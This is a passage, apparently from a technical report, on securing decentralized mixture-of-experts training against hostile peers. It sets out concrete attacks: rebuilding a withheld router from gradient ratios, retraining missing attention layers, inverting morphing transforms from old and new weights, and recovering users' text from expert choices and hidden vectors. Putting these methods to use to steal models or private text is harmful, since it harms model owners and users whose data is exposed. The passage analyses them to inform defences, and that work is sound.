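Experts drop out constantly while a DMoE model trains, and Ryabinin and Gusev expect this to give the experts overlapping abilities. If they are right, a DMoE model should work better with a random subset of its experts than Qwen3 does, because Qwen3 was trained with every expert present.

The failures in their tests were mild compared with what a coalition faces. If each layer uses four chosen experts and the failure rate is 10%, three or more of them are missing about 0.4% of the time. For a coalition with a quarter of the experts, that happens 74% of the time, and the model would have had almost no training in that situation. Raising the failure rate during training would provide more, but would presumably make the complete model somewhat worse.

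Load balancing is a second reason to expect experts to overlap. Developers often add a term to the training objective that pushes the router to use all experts equally, so that no processor sits idle. Salim and colleagues argue that this forces tokens onto unsuitable experts and leaves many experts doing the same work. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured how evenly a router spreads its preferences for each token, on a scale where 100% means no preference. The score was 91% for gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an unusually strong balancing term, and 74% for Mixtral. When a quarter of the experts were removed at random, gpt-oss-20b kept 87% of its average score over eleven tests, and Mixtral kept 81% over seven. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and the sets of tests differed. The fall in gpt-oss-20b's AIME score shows that even its experts are far from interchangeable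 on hard problems.

SPES also makes experts more interchangeable by blending similar ones early in training, although its nodes already hold the whole model. In a network meant to keep its weights secret, these techniques make a stolen subset of experts more useful, because the remaining experts can more easily stand in for the missing ones, just as they do when a volunteer's computer crashes.

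## Whether the router and shared layers can keep the model secret

Experts can't turn text into predictions without the router and the shared layers, which make up only about 5% of the example model. A network could therefore give experts to anyone and keep that 5% on trusted machines. Even a stranger who collected all 2,048 experts would then not have a working model.

The defence fails if strangers already have the shared layers, if an attacker can easily rebuild them, or if the trusted machines are too slow to run them for everyone.

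### Who has the shared layers now

Most existing schemes, including FoMoE, SPES and Parallax, give the shared layers to every participant that processes text. In PC-MoE, Zhang and colleagues claim to protect each party's own layers, but a party that obtained everyone's experts could run the model with its own complete set of those layers, without needing anyone else's.

Two kinds of participant work without the shared layers: expert workers in the second version of Parallax, and hivemind users who run only an expert server. A network that wants to withhold the shared layers would have to limit all untrusted peers to roles like these and run every trainer itself.

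Withholding layers also does little to keep a model secret if it began as a published one. SPES's 9-billion-weight model, for example, started from Qwen3-1.7B, whose attention layers anyone can download. Only the changes made since then would be secret.

### Rebuilding a missing router

The 32 routers in the example model have 8.4 million weights in total. Several research groups have trained new routers for other purposes with little training. *DIVE into MoE* (2025) converts an ordinary language model into a mixture of experts, so it has to create routers from scratch. It trains them on a tiny amount of data with all the experts active, because a router learns nothing about the experts that top-k selection leaves out. Most of the retraining data goes into the experts, and an attacker who already had finished experts could skip that stage.

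*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) studies a setting closer to the attacker's. Its experts are small add-ons to a language model, each trained on a different kind of reasoning. They stay frozen while one linear router and some adjustments to attention are trained to select among them. A limited number of samples is enough because the experts can already do the reasoning and the router only needs to learn which to use. Experts trained on separate subjects are presumably easier to tell apart than 64 experts trained together in one layer.

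One can even find good choices of expert without training a router. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) directly adjust the routing scores of each token in a reference text until the model predicts that text as well as possible. They store the adjusted scores and reuse them for similar tokens. This method beat the unmodified model and was competitive with fine-tuning. It falls back on the original router when it finds no similar token, so a thief would need a substitute for that router.

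Some models have no router to withhold. Sani and colleagues mention one alternative to a learned router, hash layers, in which a fixed function of the token picks the expert. In the routing-free models of Liu and colleagues, each expert's own weights determine whether it activates, so anyone who holds the experts also holds the routing.

In a peer-to-peer network, an attacker has a better source than any of these, because the trainers' requests reveal the router. A coalition that hosts all the experts of a layer can see which k experts the router chose for each vector, and it can fit a new router to those choices. During training it can do better. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share, so the gradient that the trainer sends to expert i is gᵢ times a vector that is the same for every expert the token used. Comparing the gradients for two experts gives the ratio of their shares,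 and:

ln(gᵢ / gⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ = x · (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the router's column for expert i. In the four-expert example, shares of 0.73 and 0.27 have a ratio of 2.7, whose natural logarithm is 1.0, which matches the difference between the scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The hosts know x, so each token gives them one linear equation in the router's weights.

They only need the differences between columns, since adding the same vector to every column changes neither the top k nor the shares. *DistMoE* (2026) assembles one router from pieces that separate clients trained. For the same reason, scores from different pieces are not directly comparable, so it sets the score of an expert that all the clients share to zero and measures the others against it.

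One layer of the example model has 63 × 4096 = 258,048 unknown differences, so the coalition needs at least that many tokens. A busy network would supply them in minutes. Compressing the gradients would add noise, so the coalition would need more tokens. The trainer can't remove the shares from the gradients without changing how much each expert learns from each token. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, but it follows directly from the layer's formula, so withholding only the router protects very little.

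### Rebuilding missing attention

Attention is a bigger obstacle, with 2.1 billion weights in the example model. The closest experiment is in *Attention Editing* (2026), where Cheng, Yang and colleagues tried to give finished models a more efficient form of attention. They replaced nearly all the attention weights in Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B with random numbers, which left the models unable to answer any questions. They then trained the new attention while keeping the feed-forward weights frozen.

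The training had two stages. In the first, each attention layer trained separately. It received the vectors that had entered the same layer in the original model and learned to reproduce the vectors that had come out. This prevents the errors of one bad layer from spoiling the input of the next. In the second stage, the whole model learned to match the original's next-token probabilities. The two stages used 2 billion and 6 billion tokens, against the 36 trillion on which Qwen3 was trained. These are the results for one of the two new forms of attention, and the other gave similar scores:

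| Model | MMLU | C-Eval, with reasoning | GSM8K, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 74.5% | 83.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, new attention | 71.8% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 78.7% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, new attention | 77.0% | 81.1% | 94.4% |

The largest losses are on C-Eval, a test of general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that feed-forward networks store a model's knowledge and attention retrieves it, so only the retrieval had to be relearned. If this is right, expert sharding gives untrusted peers the stored knowledge and withholds only the part that is easier to retrain.

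*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the cost. It reports replacing the attention in models of up to 72 billion weights with a different mechanism, using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000, and its longest stage processed 500 million tokens in 54 hours on eight GPUs. Cheng and colleagues used 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as that stage, but the example model uses only about 4.3 billion weights for each token, a seventeenth of 72 billion. At the same speed per weight, the job would take eight GPUs roughly two days.

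Rebuilding the missing layers would be harder for an attacker than it was for these researchers. Goldstein and colleagues started from the original attention weights, which the attacker lacks. Cheng and colleagues kept the last matrix in each attention layer, along with the embeddings and the output layer. Both groups also had the complete original model to imitate.

Imitating a model from its outputs alone works much less well. *Taylor Unswift* (2024), which proposes a way to protect feed-forward weights, tests this by resetting the protected weights of Llama-3-8B and trying to relearn them from the original's output probabilities. The resulting perplexity is above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. This was one attempt by researchers defending their own method, but Cheng and colleagues also found that training on outputs from the start stalls because errors in the early layers accumulate.

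Whether the model stays secret depends on whether an attacker can access its internals. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes an attack on a model in which the owner has replaced some modules with "locked" substitutes. The attacker can run each locked module, so it first fits an ordinary module to the locked one's behaviour and then trains on the outputs. On Qwen3-0.6B this took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a fifth more than locking the model took. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training that model on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 17,000 times as many as the attack.

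Expert hosts are close to having this inside view, because the trainer sends them the model's internal vectors. A coalition that hosts every expert sees the vector x that leaves attention in each layer. It can compute the layer's output y, which is the input to the next layer's attention, and it then receives the x that this attention produces. Cheng and colleagues used these pairs of attention inputs and outputs in their first stage. The trainer can make the pairs harder to use by shuffling together tokens from different texts, so that the coalition has to work out which vectors belong together, and by normalising the vectors before sending them, which removes their lengths.

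The coalition would still lack the embeddings and the output layer. Long and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and others showing that limited queries to a model's public interface are enough to steal its output projection. Without such an attack, the coalition would have to train these parts on text.

A small coalition with only a quarter of the experts can rarely compute y, because it seldom hosts every expert that a token uses. It would also be missing most of the earlier tokens, which attention mixes in. Withholding the shared layers therefore protects against a few dishonest peers in a large network, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who has gathered nearly all the experts, which is the case it was meant for.

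Long and colleagues discuss this kind of attack in general terms: an attacker who holds most of a model freezes it and trains the rest. They judge that a model is probably safe if this costs more than a tenth as much as the original training. Nobody has measured the cost for a mixture of experts that is missing its attention layers, but Cheng and colleagues used 8 billion tokens, about 1/4,500 of the number used to train Qwen3.

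### What the trusted machines would have to carry

If the network runs all the shared layers on its own machines, every vector has to travel from those machines to the experts and back. A vector in the example model has 4,096 values of 2 bytes, or 8.2 kilobytes. Suppose each token uses four experts on separate hosts, as in Ryabinin and Gusev's tests. The traffic for one token is then:

8,192 bytes × 4 experts × 32 layers × 2 directions = 2.1 megabytes

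A link that carries 100 megabits per second in total can handle about six tokens per second across all users. A server with a 10-gigabit connection could handle about 600. Using two experts per token would double these speeds, and using 8-bit values would double them again.

The layers have to run one after another. If each of 32 layers needs a 100-millisecond round trip to the hosts, each user would wait 3.2 seconds for every token, however much data the link can carry.

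In training, backward requests raise the number of vectors per expert from two to five, which brings the traffic to 5.2 megabytes per token. To match the Agora run's 170,000 tokens per second, the trusted machines would need the equivalent of more than 700 ten-gigabit connections. Agora compressed its vectors to about a hundredth of their size, and the same compression here would reduce the connections needed to seven or eight. But Agora compressed only at the six boundaries between its seven stages, while this design would compress the traffic to and from every expert in 32 layers.

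The trusted machines would also do about 45% of the arithmetic if each token used four experts, and more if it used two, so the volunteers would mainly contribute memory. For the example model, a single server with an additional 103 gigabytes of memory could hold all the experts without volunteers, so the arrangement makes sense only for much larger models.

*CipherGenome* (2026) uses this split to protect the user's data from untrusted servers. The user's side does the shared work and sends the experts' matrix multiplications to the servers in encrypted form. The model is a 15.1-billion-weight mixture of experts for genomes, and its weights are public, so the scheme doesn't need to keep them secret.

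Withholding part of the model requires much less data transfer in a pipeline. Pluralis kept the first and last stages of its 2026 run on its own machines, so each token's vector went out to the volunteers once and came back once. For a width of 4096, this takes 16 kilobytes per token without compression, 1/128 of the traffic with four separately hosted experts in each layer. The withheld stages also contained feed-forward weights, which the attention experiments suggest are the harder part to replace.

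### Lessons from secure enclaves

A network that doesn't trust a computer's owner could instead rely on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates selected code and data from everything else on the machine, including software that the owner runs as administrator. A volunteer's trainer could keep the shared layers inside an enclave and leave the experts outside. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), running a whole model in a processor's enclave is inefficient because the enclave multiplies large matrices more slowly than a GPU and adds memory and transfer overhead.

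Researchers have therefore spent years on a defence similar to withholding. They keep a small, sensitive part of a model in the enclave and run most of the computation on the GPU, whose memory its owner can read. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several such designs. Early ones, such as DarkneTZ and Occlumency, left the weights on the GPU unmodified, as expert hosts do today. Later ones disguise them. ShadowNet shuffles and rescales the filters of image networks. NNSplitter alters only about 0.002% of the weights and stores the true values in the enclave. ArrowCloak combines shuffling and rescaling with a mask, a matrix built from a few factors that it adds to the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) compares the later approach to a lock and key, since the weights are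 useless without a secret that stays in the enclave.

Attackers have broken several of these disguises. The ArrowMatch attack undid shuffling and rescaling by matching the disguised columns to those of a public model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports an attack that breaks ArrowCloak by exploiting the simple structure of its mask, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes weaknesses in schemes that prepare their random noise in advance.

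These attacks recover the disguised weights but do not rebuild the part inside the enclave, so they give little evidence of how hard it is to replace missing attention. ArrowMatch also needs a public model related to the target, which would not exist if the target were trained from scratch. But the designers of these defenses have moved on from withholding one part and leaving the rest readable, which suggests that withholding a part is not enough, and they have had trouble finding a disguise that withstands attack.

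Some systems extend the enclave to the GPU, which would remove the need to split the model. Such hardware is mostly found in data centres, so a network of volunteers can't count on having it.

### Morphing: weights that keep changing

Morphing, which Long and colleagues designed for pipelines, changes the weights in a series of steps.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its vectors by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. The two stages pick a random invertible matrix T. The first replaces V with VT and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U. The result is unchanged because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU, but the vectors that travel between the stages are now in different coordinates. The stages then discard T, and at the next step they apply a new random matrix on top of the old one.

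An attacker who copies the first stage after step 3 and the second after step 7 has to connect them by inserting T₄T₅T₆T₇, the product of the matrices from steps 4 through 7. Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix. A newcomer may learn the matrix of the latest step, so the network makes every machine wait two steps before joining. Otherwise an attacker could move between stages and know every matrix it needed.

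The protection is stronger for transformers. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector, so the stage must change the incoming vector's coordinates too. It does this with an extra matrix that depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. All the stages therefore have to match one another, and an attacker needs all of them within three consecutive steps.

Morphing helps more when the model is split into more stages. The earlier attacker, with 1% of the machines, had an 80% chance of collecting all four stages in thirty reassignments. If each reassignment comes with a morphing step, Long and colleagues' formula puts that chance at 12%, but it rises to 90% after 500 steps. With 32 stages, the chance for any particular group of three steps is about 2 in 10¹⁹. Long and colleagues also propose keeping each machine in the first stage it is assigned, which slows the attacker further.

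Llama 3.2 1B gave the same predictions after 10,000 morphing steps, apart from tiny rounding differences. Morphing also adds little overhead. A step every 30 seconds added 3% to response times, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to GPU memory. In training, a step every 100 updates added 1.6% to the running time. The matrices have to be orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or mirror vectors without stretching them, because other kinds made training drift. Adam and AdamW, which many projects use, store an average of squared gradients. Squaring loses the signs, so the stages can't convert that average to the new coordinates. Long and colleagues used Muon, which avoids this problem.

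In another experiment, an attacker collected every layer of Llama 3.2 1B at different times and retrained the mismatched model on text. Before retraining, its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch would need, and reaching 17 took about 80%. On this evidence, the stolen layers save an attacker less than half of the training, and even less if the attacker wants a better model.

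The test covers only one way of using the stolen layers, in which the attacker retrains about a billion weights. This is wasteful because only one 2048 × 2048 bridge matrix (4.2 million entries) is missing at each boundary. The paper reports no attempt to learn only the bridge matrices while freezing everything else. That may be hard too, but the 60% figure does not show that it is.

Long and colleagues consider an attacker who calculates the bridge matrix, T̂, directly. If the same input passes a boundary at both times, the earlier and later vectors, X and X′, satisfy X′ = XT̂. With enough independent vectors, the attacker can solve this for T̂. They judge the attack impractical because the network spreads random data over many pipelines, and a peer that sent false vectors on purpose would stand out.

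This reply is more convincing for training than for a finished model that answers questions, because an attacker can also be a user. It can submit the same long prompts at both times, repeating them until one reaches a machine that it controls. It would recognise the prompts because orthogonal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The requests would not look suspicious. A network could make the attack harder by limiting how many requests each user can send, but one person can pose as many users, just as one person can pose as many hosts.

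Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method's security depends on most participants being honest, and that they simulated everything on single machines, without a real network or attacks that exploit timing or memory use. They also warn that nobody could inspect or switch off a model whose weights are never in one place, which would hamper safety evaluations.

### Morphing when experts sit on different peers

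The paper lists a gated sum, which has the same form as a mixture-of-experts layer, among the building blocks that can be morphed. But Long and colleagues tested only models without experts, and nobody seems to have published an extension. Their construction is therefore the only basis for predicting what morphing would do for a mixture of experts.

Layer sharding poses no new problem, because all of a layer's experts are in one stage, and the stage's hosts can change them together with the router.

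Expert sharding is different because all the experts of a layer read the same vector and the trainer adds up their outputs. If expert 5 returned its output in one set of coordinates and expert 40 in another, the sum would be meaningless. All 64 experts must therefore share one transform T for their inputs and one transform S for their outputs. In terms of the expert's three matrices, a morphing step is:

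A → T⁻¹A, B → T⁻¹B, C → CS

The trainers change attention and the router to match.

Under expert sharding with two experts per layer on each peer, every peer takes part in every transform of the model, whereas a peer in a 32-peer pipeline learns only the transforms for its own layer. An attacker who keeps one peer online can therefore record all the transforms and use them to update the experts that its other peers copied earlier, so that the copies work together as if the model had never been morphed.

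Hiding T from the peers doesn't fix this. Suppose a trusted server did the multiplication and sent out only the finished weights. A peer that kept its old matrix W now also has the new one, W′ = T⁻¹W. If W is square and has full rank, meaning that it has an inverse, the peer can calculate T⁻¹ = W′W⁻¹. Here is an example with a width of 2:

```
W  = [ 2  0 ]      W' = [ 0 -1 ]
     [ 0  1 ]           [ 2  0 ]

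T⁻¹ = W' W⁻¹ = [ 0 -1 ] [ 0.5  0 ]  =  [ 0 -1 ]
               [ 2  0 ] [ 0    1 ]     [ 1  0 ]
```

Here T is a quarter turn. Multiplying T⁻¹ by W gives W′ again, so the answer is right. A trainer can do the same calculation with any of the four square matrices in an attention layer.

Confining the shared layers to a few trusted peers stops strangers from using attention matrices in this way, but an expert host doesn't need them. An expert's matrices A and B each have 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns. Side by side they form a square matrix, which almost always has an inverse, so one expert is enough to find T. The output matrices C of the host's two experts, stacked one above the other, give S in the same way. If training has changed the weights a little between the two copies, the answer is approximate, but knowing that the transform is orthogonal helps to correct it. Morphing would then add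 almost no protection, and the model's secrecy would again depend on how hard it is to rebuild the shared layers.

If strangers can be trainers, a peer doesn't need to stay online. Before leaving, it runs a few thousand tokens of text through the model and saves the vectors at every layer. When it returns, it runs the same text again and solves for the bridge matrices. The solution is exact if the model has finished training, and the requests are ordinary.

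The network could instead give each peer experts from only one layer. A peer would then learn only that layer's transforms, and an attacker would need to keep peers in all 32 layers, roughly as in a pipeline. But the network would lose fault tolerance, a main reason for sharding by expert.

Another option is to move the experts at every morphing step, so that peers seldom hold the same expert before and after. Each peer would have to download 3.2 gigabytes per step, which takes more than four minutes at 100 megabits per second, so steps couldn't happen every 30 seconds. Moving the experts would stop a single peer in most layers, since it has only a 6% chance of keeping one of its two experts in a layer. It wouldn't stop the coalition of eight, which holds 16 of the 64 experts in each layer and would on average keep four of them after the step, twice as many as it needs.

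The trainers could also use a different transform for each host and convert every vector they send and receive. Converting a vector with a full 4096 × 4096 matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications, and each call to an expert needs two conversions, or 33.6 million multiplications. Running the expert takes only about 25.2 million, so the trainer would do less work by running it directly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* points out that enclave designers face the same constraint, since preparing the work and recovering the result must take much less computation than the multiplication they hand over. Shuffling and rescaling the values would take little enough computation. But two hosts in the same coalition often receive the same token's vector, each in its own coordinates. After about 4,096 such tokens, they can solve for the matrix that converts one set of coordinates into the other,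 whichever kind of transform the trainers use.

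## What routing reveals about the text being processed

The router chooses experts based on a token's vector, so anyone who learns which experts it chose also learns something about the token. In a pipeline, this choice stays inside one stage, but in an expert-sharded network it determines where the trainer sends its requests, which other people can observe. Observers might use these requests to read a user's prompt or a contributor's private training text. This risk matters little to a group that trains only on public web pages.

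### Why the same word tends to get the same experts

Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, but this does little to obscure the token itself. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) compared the sentence "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" were far apart, but those for the words that followed had hardly changed. In deeper layers of Llama-3.2, the vectors for common words such as "the" and "which" formed separate clusters, whatever text came before them.

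The router multiplies each token's vector by fixed columns, so two occurrences of a word get similar scores and often the same experts. A single layer's choice can't distinguish every token. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks 4 of 32 experts, which gives 35,960 possible combinations for a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. But the model has 24 layers, and each layer's choice gives more information about the token.

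Identifying one token from that vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits of information, and the expert choices in 24 layers could supply up to 363. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, estimate about 206 bits in practice, because the router uses some sets of experts much more often than others. Even that estimate is too high because the layers' choices partly repeat one another, especially in the first seven layers, but the actual amount is still well above 17.6 bits.

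### Reading text from expert choices

Nuriyev and Kulp tested whether an attacker can turn these choices back into text. Their attacker knows which four experts each token used in each layer, but has no scores, vectors or router weights. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded the choices. They then trained two decoders. One is a small network that considers each token separately. The other is a transformer that reads the choices for a 32-token passage together, so it can use a word's neighbours on both sides. They tested on 10 million tokens held back from training:

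| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in first five guesses | Correct token in first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Transformer, whole passage | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

At 91.2% accuracy, about three tokens in a 32-token passage are wrong on average, so a reader could usually follow it. To imitate an attacker with imperfect measurements, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a growing share of the recorded expert choices with random ones. Accuracy fell, but the attack still recovered text. They recommend that operators guard expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

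The attacker in the study saw the router's choices at every layer and had trained on choices from the same model. The study did not measure accuracy with fewer layers or on a different model, and it did not test long passages systematically. Training examples are easy to get in an open network because a trainer sees every choice the router makes for its own text, but seeing every choice for someone else's text is harder.

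### Who can see the choices

Lookups reveal little about the text to DHT nodes. Each node handles lookups only for the names it stores, and trainers look up names for whole batches. In the example model, each token uses 2 of the 64 experts in a layer, so a batch of 2,048 tokens almost certainly uses all 64, and the lookups then reveal nothing about any particular token. A trainer that generates a reply one token at a time would reveal more, but it would have to cache the hosts' addresses to reply at a reasonable speed, and would then make few lookups.

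An internet provider can learn more, because encryption hides the contents of requests but not their destinations, and anyone can look up in the DHT which address hosts which experts. Suppose 32 hosts each hold two experts in every layer of the example model. As a trainer generates a reply, each new token causes requests to one or two hosts per layer. Someone watching the trainer's connection gets about 9 of the 11 bits in the router's choice at each layer, which puts them in nearly the same position as Nuriyev and Kulp's attacker. The prompt is safer than the reply, because the trainer processes all of the prompt's tokens at once, so their requests overlap.

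Other software on a rented machine may also be able to observe which experts are chosen. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) ran a program on the same Intel processor core as a model and inferred the model's choice of expert by timing how long part of the chip took to wake from a power-saving state.

### What reaches an expert host

An expert host sees a routing choice only when the router picks one of its own experts. A host with two experts per layer receives about 6% of the tokens in each layer. Knowing which of its experts a token used would give it at most 13 bits over 32 layers, while identifying one of 128,000 possible tokens can take 17 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp's result therefore does not apply to a single host that sees only the routing choices. A coalition of eight hosts would get up to about 100 bits and might decode a good deal of the text.

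But hosts don't need the routing choices to infer the text, because every request also contains the token's vector. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a token from its vector alone. They designed it for networks like Petals, where a participant can host layers and also send its own text through the model, as a Learning@home worker can.

With about 200 examples of each token, the classifier identified more than 90% of tokens at every depth tested in four models when the attacker's text resembled the victim's. Another version, trained on Wikipedia text with random sequences added to cover missing tokens, was tested on invented personal records. It identified 92% to 98% of tokens from vectors near the start of the models and 81% to 86% from vectors at the end. None of the four models was a mixture of experts, but the method does not depend on that.

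A host also gets another chance to receive each token at every layer. In the example model, there are 2,016 possible pairs of experts in a layer, and 1,891 of them include neither of the host's two experts. The chance that a token reaches the host at least once is therefore:

1 − (1891 / 2016)³² = 87%

This average holds even if the router uses some experts far more than others, as long as the network assigns experts at random, separately for each layer. The table gives the same calculation for other peers. For PC-MoE, the calculation uses Zhang and colleagues' assumption that each chosen expert is equally likely to be with any of the eight parties.

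| Peer | Tokens received in one layer | Tokens received at least once in 8 layers | Tokens received at least once in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with 2 of 64 experts per layer, 32 layers | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| Coalition of eight such hosts, 32 layers | 44% | 99% | Practically 100% |
| One of eight PC-MoE parties, 16 layers | 23% | 88% | 99% |

A single host could therefore probably identify most of the tokens in a text, but only in fragments, some from layer 3 and others from layer 20, and perhaps mixed with tokens from other texts. Names and medical terms can be sensitive even without the surrounding sentence.

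To train the classifier, the attacker needs vectors whose tokens it already knows. A peer that is also a trainer can make them from its own text. For the first layer, it can do this without contacting other peers, because the vectors entering those experts depend only on the embeddings and attention. A peer that only hosts experts lacks these parts, but if the network serves the public, it could send prompts as an ordinary user and look for the resulting vectors among the requests it receives.

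In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues propose Cascade, a defence that divides a prompt's tokens among several nodes, and find it secure against their own attack and earlier ones. According to the paper's conference summary, their attack reconstructs prompts almost perfectly from shuffled internal data, so shuffling alone is a weak defence.

In any one layer, an expert host also receives only some of the tokens. But the router selects which ones, and a host with experts in every layer eventually receives most of them. Putting all of a peer's experts in one layer would expose even more. In the 32-peer example, each peer would host a whole layer's experts and receive every token.

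Experts that contain attention have a different weakness, because the hosts chosen in each layer receive the vectors of every token in the sequence, in order. The routing choices alone contain far too little information to reconstruct the text. In Ryabinin and Gusev's language-model test, each of the 16 layers had 16 experts and used four of them, and hivemind's router chooses once for a whole sequence. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the choices across all layers amount to at most 173 bits, about a third of a bit per token.

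### PC-MoE's privacy test

Zhang and colleagues claim "provably strong privacy guarantees" for their scheme if the parties are semi-honest and large coalitions are rare. They argue that a token uses only k experts spread over n parties, so on average a party receives k/n vectors per token in each layer, or a quarter of a vector if k is 2 and n is 8. If each extra member also makes a coalition half as likely, they calculate that the risk is a quarter of that in a model whose experts are all shared. But their model has 16 expert layers, and by the calculation in the table, 99% of tokens reach any given party at least once.

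They also tested an attack on gradients. The gradients here are the corrections to the experts' weights, and the attacker searches for a text that would have produced them. As a worst case, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the gradients from every expert layer, which is more than any party would have. They ran ten reconstructions on each of three datasets, with 1,000 search steps each, and scored the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the original text:

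| Dataset | Overlap of single words (ROUGE-1) | Overlap of word pairs (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 7.6% | 0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.7% | 0% |
| AGIEval | 2.3% | 0% |

The recovered texts are lists of unrelated words, so this attack clearly failed. But it used none of the vectors that the parties send one another. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats attacks on gradients and attacks on vectors as separate, complementary lines of research, and a defence against one may not work against the other. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack that uses the vectors or one that uses the expert choices.

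The parties in PC-MoE are also well equipped for a vector attack. They all start with the same shared layers and router, so each can produce labelled vectors from its own text. Their copies drift apart during training, but this may not matter much. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, compared a model's vectors for the same text before and after fine-tuning and found that the similarity was close to 100% in the early layers and still above 50% in the later ones.

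Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to share experts only in the later layers. This would keep the early layers' vectors with the party that produced them, but about 88% of tokens would still reach each party in the later layers. When the parties shared experts only in the last 8 of the 16 layers, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.7%, against 45.5% when they shared experts in all 16. Each party had to keep its own copy of the early experts, which uses up some of the memory savings. Zhang and colleagues saw no need for this remedy because they considered sharing every layer safe.

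### The view from a pipeline stage

The host of a pipeline stage receives, in order, the vector of every token in the texts it processes. Researchers have studied almost the same situation in split inference, where a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and a server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack. The server starts with random input vectors, runs them through its own copy of the user's layers, and adjusts them until the result matches what the user sent. It then replaces each input vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table.

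After five layers of Qwen3-8B, the attack recovered 99.5% of the tokens and took about seven minutes per prompt on one high-end consumer graphics card. Adding noise to the vectors didn't help much. At a noise variance of 0.1, 95% of the tokens that the attack reconstructed from Qwen3-0.6B were still correct. At a variance of 1, 4% were correct, but the model's answers also became useless.

This attack requires the weights of the layers below. It also requires every vector in the passage, because attention mixes them. A stage host receives all the vectors, but an expert host is usually missing some, so it would have to rely on a method that handles one vector at a time, such as Luo and colleagues' classifier.

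The attack gets harder further along the pipeline, but only gradually. In another test on the small Qwen3 model, Fan and colleagues set half of the values in each vector to zero. The share of reconstructed tokens that were correct fell from 99.8% after two layers to 77.7% after seven. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports a stronger result from the middle of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where its attack reconstructed an input of 4,112 tokens with a matching score of 87 out of 100.

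Dai and colleagues tested a dishonest stage host during training. The attacker held the third of six model stages and had none of the other stages' weights. It used the public version of the model being fine-tuned to produce matching pairs of text and vectors, then trained a decoder on them. The decoder's ROUGE-1 scores on private training text ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. On Bloom-7B1, it recovered 62% of email addresses and 42% of phone numbers exactly. The attack mostly failed when the decoder had a different architecture from the victim model. It also relied on a public starting model, which a group training in secret from scratch would not provide.

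Recovery varies with the text and with how much the network compresses the vectors. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), the same attack on small GPT-2 models recovered every token of templated clinical notes, 65% of code and 63% of Wikipedia text. In another test, compressing each vector from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 left average recovery between 19% and 69%, depending on the set-up. Agora compressed its vectors to about a hundredth of their size, far more than in that test, so its stage hosts may have been able to recover less text.

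Spare copies change the comparison between stage hosts and expert hosts. If 64 peers share the example model, with two copies of everything, and trainers choose between the copies at random, a stage host receives half of the texts in full and nothing of the rest, while an expert host receives about 64% of the tokens of every text. If a user has one very sensitive prompt, each stage host has a 50% chance of receiving none of it, but with expert sharding nearly every host receives some of it.

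Defences that alter the vectors are easier to apply in a pipeline, where they only have to protect the boundaries between stages. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) adds small trained modules that remove information about the tokens before the vectors leave the user's machine. The modules cut the attack's success rate by more than 30% and added less than 9% to response time. They protected medical terms, names and identifiers better than common words. A trainer in the example model would need such protection for every request in 32 layers, and each expert would have to work with the altered vectors.

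## How a hostile peer can corrupt experts and routing

An expert host can return any vector. Ryabinin and Gusev argue that a mixture of experts has some resistance to this because a malicious expert affects only the small fraction of inputs that pass through it. They also warn that one expert returning wrong outputs or gradients could compromise the whole network's output and damage other peers through the backward pass. The outcome depends on the number of hosts, the length of the texts and what the malicious host returns.

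### How far one wrong answer spreads

In the example model, the router picks 2 of 64 experts for each token, so one expert processes about 3% of the tokens in its layer. But attention mixes each token's vector into those of later tokens, so one damaged vector can affect the rest of the text. The chance that a 100-token text never uses a particular expert is only 4%.

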